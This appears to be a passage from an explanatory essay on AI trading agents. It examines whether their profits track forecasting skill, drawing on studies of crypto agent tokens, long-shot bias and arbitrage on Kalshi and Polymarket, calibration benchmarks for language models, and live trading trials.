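These tests contain fewer independent bets than assets or trades. Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, as do technology shares. A model that makes 1,418 trades in two weeks may be repeating the same bet many times.

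### Whether money follows performance

In the betting market, agents that win have more money for their next bets. Outside investors could strengthen this effect by moving their money to agents with good records, but they may have other reasons to invest. In May 2026, after most models had lost money in both seasons of Alpha Arena, Nof1 raised $15 million, about 40 times the amount the models had traded. One of the lead investors, SUI Group, described AI-run finance as "one of the most compelling opportunities ahead". The investors were investing in Nof1's future software, so the models' losses need not have deterred them.

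The link is weaker still for agents that have their own cryptocurrency token. A project launches a token that the public can trade and uses some of the proceeds to give its agent a treasury to invest. Yu and colleagues found that by the end of February 2026, the treasuries of 11 such projects had gained $34.3 million in total, while 925,323 token holders had together lost $191.7 million. About 62% of the holders had lost money, and the top 1% of those who had gained took 81% of the gains.

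Most of the total loss came from one project, Aiccelerate DAO, whose token holders lost an average of $16,614 each, or about $166 million altogether, although they made up only about 1% of all holders. The method may also exaggerate both gains and losses, because it treats any token that arrives in an account as a purchase at that day's price. If a founder received free tokens worth $1 million and they became worthless, this would count as a $1 million loss. The typical loss was small, with a median of about $4 for the largest project. The finding that most holders lost money is therefore more reliable than the $191.7 million figure.

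The treasuries' gains are also uncertain because they are mostly unrealized, and the treasuries often held small, rarely traded tokens that might be hard to sell at the listed price. Two of the three authors work for Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and the third has ties to Ava Labs, a blockchain company. These companies may have an interest in how investors see this market, though the results don't make it look attractive.

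Token prices had little to do with how well the agents invested. Axelrod's token reached a total value of $22.7 million, while the project's treasury never held more than $2,244. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money, but its token holders gained $24.1 million as a group. Holders of Aiccelerate DAO's token lost heavily even though its treasury was profitable. Most of the tokens peaked within a few weeks of each other around the start of 2025, which suggests that general excitement about AI agents moved prices more than any agent's results did.

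It is also unclear how much of the trading the agents did themselves, because public records show which trades a treasury made but not whether a program or a person ordered them. Developers told Yu and colleagues that few agents could carry out advanced trades on their own. Even if an agent traded well and its token rose as a result, the higher price might not give the agent more money to invest, because someone who buys a token from another holder pays that holder, not the treasury.

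## Prediction markets, where calibration can be measured

A prediction market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a 70% forecast. Unlike shares and crypto tokens, these contracts reach a final value that shows whether a forecast was right. Researchers can therefore measure the calibration of both the market and an agent, and compare both with the agent's profits. Two of the largest prediction markets are Kalshi, which got a US federal licence in 2020, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency and keeps public records of every trade.

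### Overpriced long shots

Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found the same on Kalshi, using 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. Prices were a good guide to outcomes overall, but buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made a small profit. At low prices, a small error in the probability can cause a large percentage loss. For example, if a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average.

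Kalshi's records also show who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). Counting every contract equally, takers lost an average of 31% and makers 10%, but makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%. Makers can profit without forecasting well. For example, a maker who buys "yes" from one person at 48 cents and "no" from another at 48 cents spends 96 cents and receives a dollar whichever outcome occurs.

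Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025, but their yearly estimates imply that it weakened only in part. A "yes" contract at 95 cents went from about 2.8 cents too cheap in 2024 to only 0.1 cents too cheap in early 2025, but one at 5 cents remained too expensive, by about 1.6 cents in 2024 and 1.7 cents in early 2025. The bias was also nearly as strong in the busiest markets as in most of the quieter ones.

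One reason the bias persists may be that traders would make little money by competing it away. Even in the busiest tenth of contracts, total trading averaged only about $526,000 per contract. The makers' 2.6% gain also had a standard deviation of 33% per contract, so a trader would need about 640 independent bets before the expected total gain exceeded two standard deviations of that total. A program could place that many bets, and Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that the biases will decline.

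In more recent Polymarket data, long shots still lost money by some averages but not all. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, although the margin of error includes zero. The loss was 6% when each contract counted equally. When each event counted equally, so that an election with 20 candidates counted once instead of 20 times, there was a 4% gain. The result changed because the worst long shots were in events with many contracts. The bias was clear in politics and crypto but absent in sports.

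### Arbitrage

Traders with fast programs can profit from a different kind of mispricing. If "yes" costs 47 cents and "no" costs 50, buying both guarantees a profit of 3 cents. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders extracted about $40 million from gaps like this on Polymarket, within single markets and between related ones.

At least in basketball markets, little of this profit seems to remain. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 75 million snapshots of the offers available in 173 games. During play, it found only seven usable price gaps within individual markets, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Gaps between related markets appeared 290 times and typically returned about 1%. But in 77% of cases, a trader could buy only about 15 shares on average, for a gain of about 15 cents.

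Closing these gaps makes prices consistent without making them accurate. If "yes" costs 9 cents and "no" costs 91, there is no arbitrage, even if the event has only a 5% chance of happening. An arbitrage program doesn't need to estimate that chance, so competition among such programs rewards speed, as it did among the high-frequency firms in Sweden.

### Whether the best-calibrated models earn most

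Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, built Prophet Arena, which gives language models the same news and market prices and asks them for probabilities. They measured three things on 1,367 events, mostly sports:

- Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, after grouping similar forecasts.
- The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25.
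- The return is what a bettor would get back per dollar by staking $1 on every market, on whichever side the model thought was underpriced.

Of the five models the paper highlights, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.041, and would have returned 91 cents per dollar. Grok-4 was almost as well calibrated, at 0.043, but would have returned only 86 cents. GPT-5 had the best Brier score (0.184) and the highest return (94 cents). The market's prices had a larger calibration error (0.069) than any of the five models, but a better Brier score than all of them except GPT-5, which did slightly better than the market. The margins of error on the returns were 4 to 10 cents, so the ranking by return is uncertain. Even GPT-5 would have lost money.

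*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same three measures for 12 entries, most of them newer models. The table shows seven of the entries. Here a higher score is better.

| Model | Calibration error | Forecast score | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.011 | 0.949 | +17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (base) | 0.013 | 0.916 | −4.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.017 | 0.936 | +14.2% |
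| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.031 | 0.899 | −12.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.069 | 0.871 | −4.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.078 | 0.868 | −11.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.100 | 0.848 | −5.4% |

The best-calibrated model earned the most, and the rank correlation between calibration and return across all 12 models is about 0.6. Among the nine best calibrated, the two rankings are the same except that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 swap places. Such a close match is partly luck, because many of the returns differ by less than their margins of error. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 were exceptions to the pattern, losing less money than six other models whose calibration errors were at most half as large.

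The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models forecast different numbers of markets, and each model's return comes from whichever betting rule suited it best.

### Why a calibrated agent can earn nothing

Suppose 1,000 contracts cost 70 cents each, and 700 of them pay out. One agent gives every event a 70% chance. It is perfectly calibrated, but it agrees with the price, so it has no reason to trade and earns nothing. If it traded anyway, it would lose the fee. The fee that Kalshi charged takers during the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied was

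7% × price × (1 − price),

which is about 1.5 cents on a 70-cent contract.

Another agent can tell which half of the events have an 80% chance and which half have a 60% chance, but it exaggerates the difference and assigns them probabilities of 90% and 50%, each off by 10 points. It buys "yes" on the first half, paying 70 cents for contracts worth 80, and "no" on the second half, paying 30 cents for contracts worth 40. It gains 10 cents a contract before fees and about 8.5 cents after, or $85 in total.

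Gu and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two sources of profit. In a simple version, a contract costs q, the event's true chance is p, and an agent that believes f buys f − q contracts, so it bets more when it disagrees more. Its expected profit is (f − q)(p − q), which equals

½[(q − p)² − (f − p)²] + ½(f − q)².

The first part is positive if the agent is closer to the truth than the price is. The second part grows with the agent's distance from the price and is never negative. An agent can therefore be less accurate than the market and still make money. If the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the agent believes it is 90%, the first part is −4 cents and the second is +8 cents. The agent makes a profit of 4 cents.

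The same agent would go broke if it bet by the log-optimal rule and reinvested everything. With a belief of 90% and a price of 50 cents, it would bet a net 80% of its wealth on "yes", and its wealth would typically shrink by about a quarter per bet. If it kept its stakes small, its overconfidence would not cause losses, so market competition would not remove it.

The formula also explains the returns of more recent models. These results come from 18 entries, some of which use the same model with different prompts, and assume that the bets don't move prices.

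| Model | From accuracy relative to the market | From distance to the price | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (one prompt) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (one prompt) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% |

Five of the 18 were significantly more accurate than the market, and all five made money. GPT-5.5 made money with one prompt even though it was probably less accurate than the market.

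### Stakes and timing

The same forecasts can produce very different returns depending on how bets are sized. Claude Fable 5's forecasts earned 29% when stakes were proportional to its disagreement with the price, but only about 2% when every market got an equal bet. Equal bets put as much money behind a trivial disagreement as behind a large one. If a contract priced at 5 cents has a 3% chance of paying out, a model that estimates 6% is only slightly less accurate than the price, but it loses an average of 40 cents per dollar bet. This may be one reason GPT-5 would have lost money in the earlier test.

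Fable 5 lost everything under the study's version of the Kelly rule, but the formula printed in the paper makes bets on "no" far too large. If a contract costs 90 cents and the agent puts the chance at 80%, the agent would stake 11% of its wealth on "no" under the standard Kelly rule and all of it under the printed formula. The result is therefore weak evidence against log-optimal betting.

Yang and colleagues found that several leading models made more accurate forecasts than the market well before an event, but that the market became more accurate than the models in the last hours as traders reacted to news. An agent that is more accurate than the market on average could therefore lose money if it traded mostly in those last hours.

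Models may differ more in how they bet than in what they predict. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four agents with a bookmaker over 104 matches. The agents made similar predictions and couldn't beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration and betting discipline.

### Live accounts

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money. They didn't measure calibration, but they recorded each model's win rate, the share of positions held to the end that paid off. Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate, 52%, and lost 20% of its money. GLM-4.7 had a win rate of only 31% but lost the least, 16%. Win rate doesn't account for the price paid or the size of the bet, so a trader who buys at 60 cents and wins half the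 time does worse than one who buys at 20 cents and wins a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues write that their test creates "natural selection pressure", because accurate models profit and others lose. But an owner who chose models by their first month's results would have chosen badly. Judging from the account values, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, which had lost the most by 14 February, lost the least after that, 5% and 7%. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had been among the top three, then lost 16% and 20%. With six models, this reversal could easily be chance, and a model can also lose less by trading less. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather, so many of these bets may have won or lost together.

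Gemini 3 Pro lost 31% in this test but made money for Gu and colleagues in April and May. In their 26-day trial on Kalshi, the model supplied only the probabilities, and a formula set the size of each bet. The account grew from $200 to $361 after $26 in fees, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. The formula may not explain the different results, because the two tests also differed in their dates, markets and stakes. One small account is weak evidence of lasting skill, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm. Because the results differ so much, it is hard to treat either return as a measure of how well Gemini 3 Pro forecasts.

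### Whether losers leave

There are few direct figures on how quickly losing accounts stop trading, but some Polymarket evidence is relevant. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts by how strongly they had favoured long shots. The top tenth made 27% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents, and those purchases did about as badly as other people's. Long shots also lost money for buyers at every level of experience. If losing buyers quickly learned or quit, the experienced ones should have done better.

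Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) reports that about 40% of Polymarket users are in profit. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues) found that the top 1% of these profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers, and unsuccessful ones accepted them. Traders' results persisted modestly from month to month, but the researchers caution that this may come from sample selection. If unlucky accounts quit, for example, the remaining accounts would look more consistent than they are.

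Another study, described in The Jerusalem Post, did find lasting skill. Of the accounts classed as skilled in one sample of events, 44% were still skilled in another, compared with roughly 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. But anyone who copied the richest accounts would mostly be copying lucky traders. Only 12% of the biggest winners beat a benchmark based on 10,000 simulations of their trades with random outcomes, and about 60% of the apparently lucky winners lost money on other events.

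When losing traders leave, new customers can replace their money. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* points out that Polymarket, unlike many bookmakers, doesn't restrict people who keep winning, and that conditions for systematic traders improve as more amateurs arrive. A program's profits on Polymarket may therefore depend on the platform's growth as well as on the program's forecasts, and could disappear if that growth stopped.
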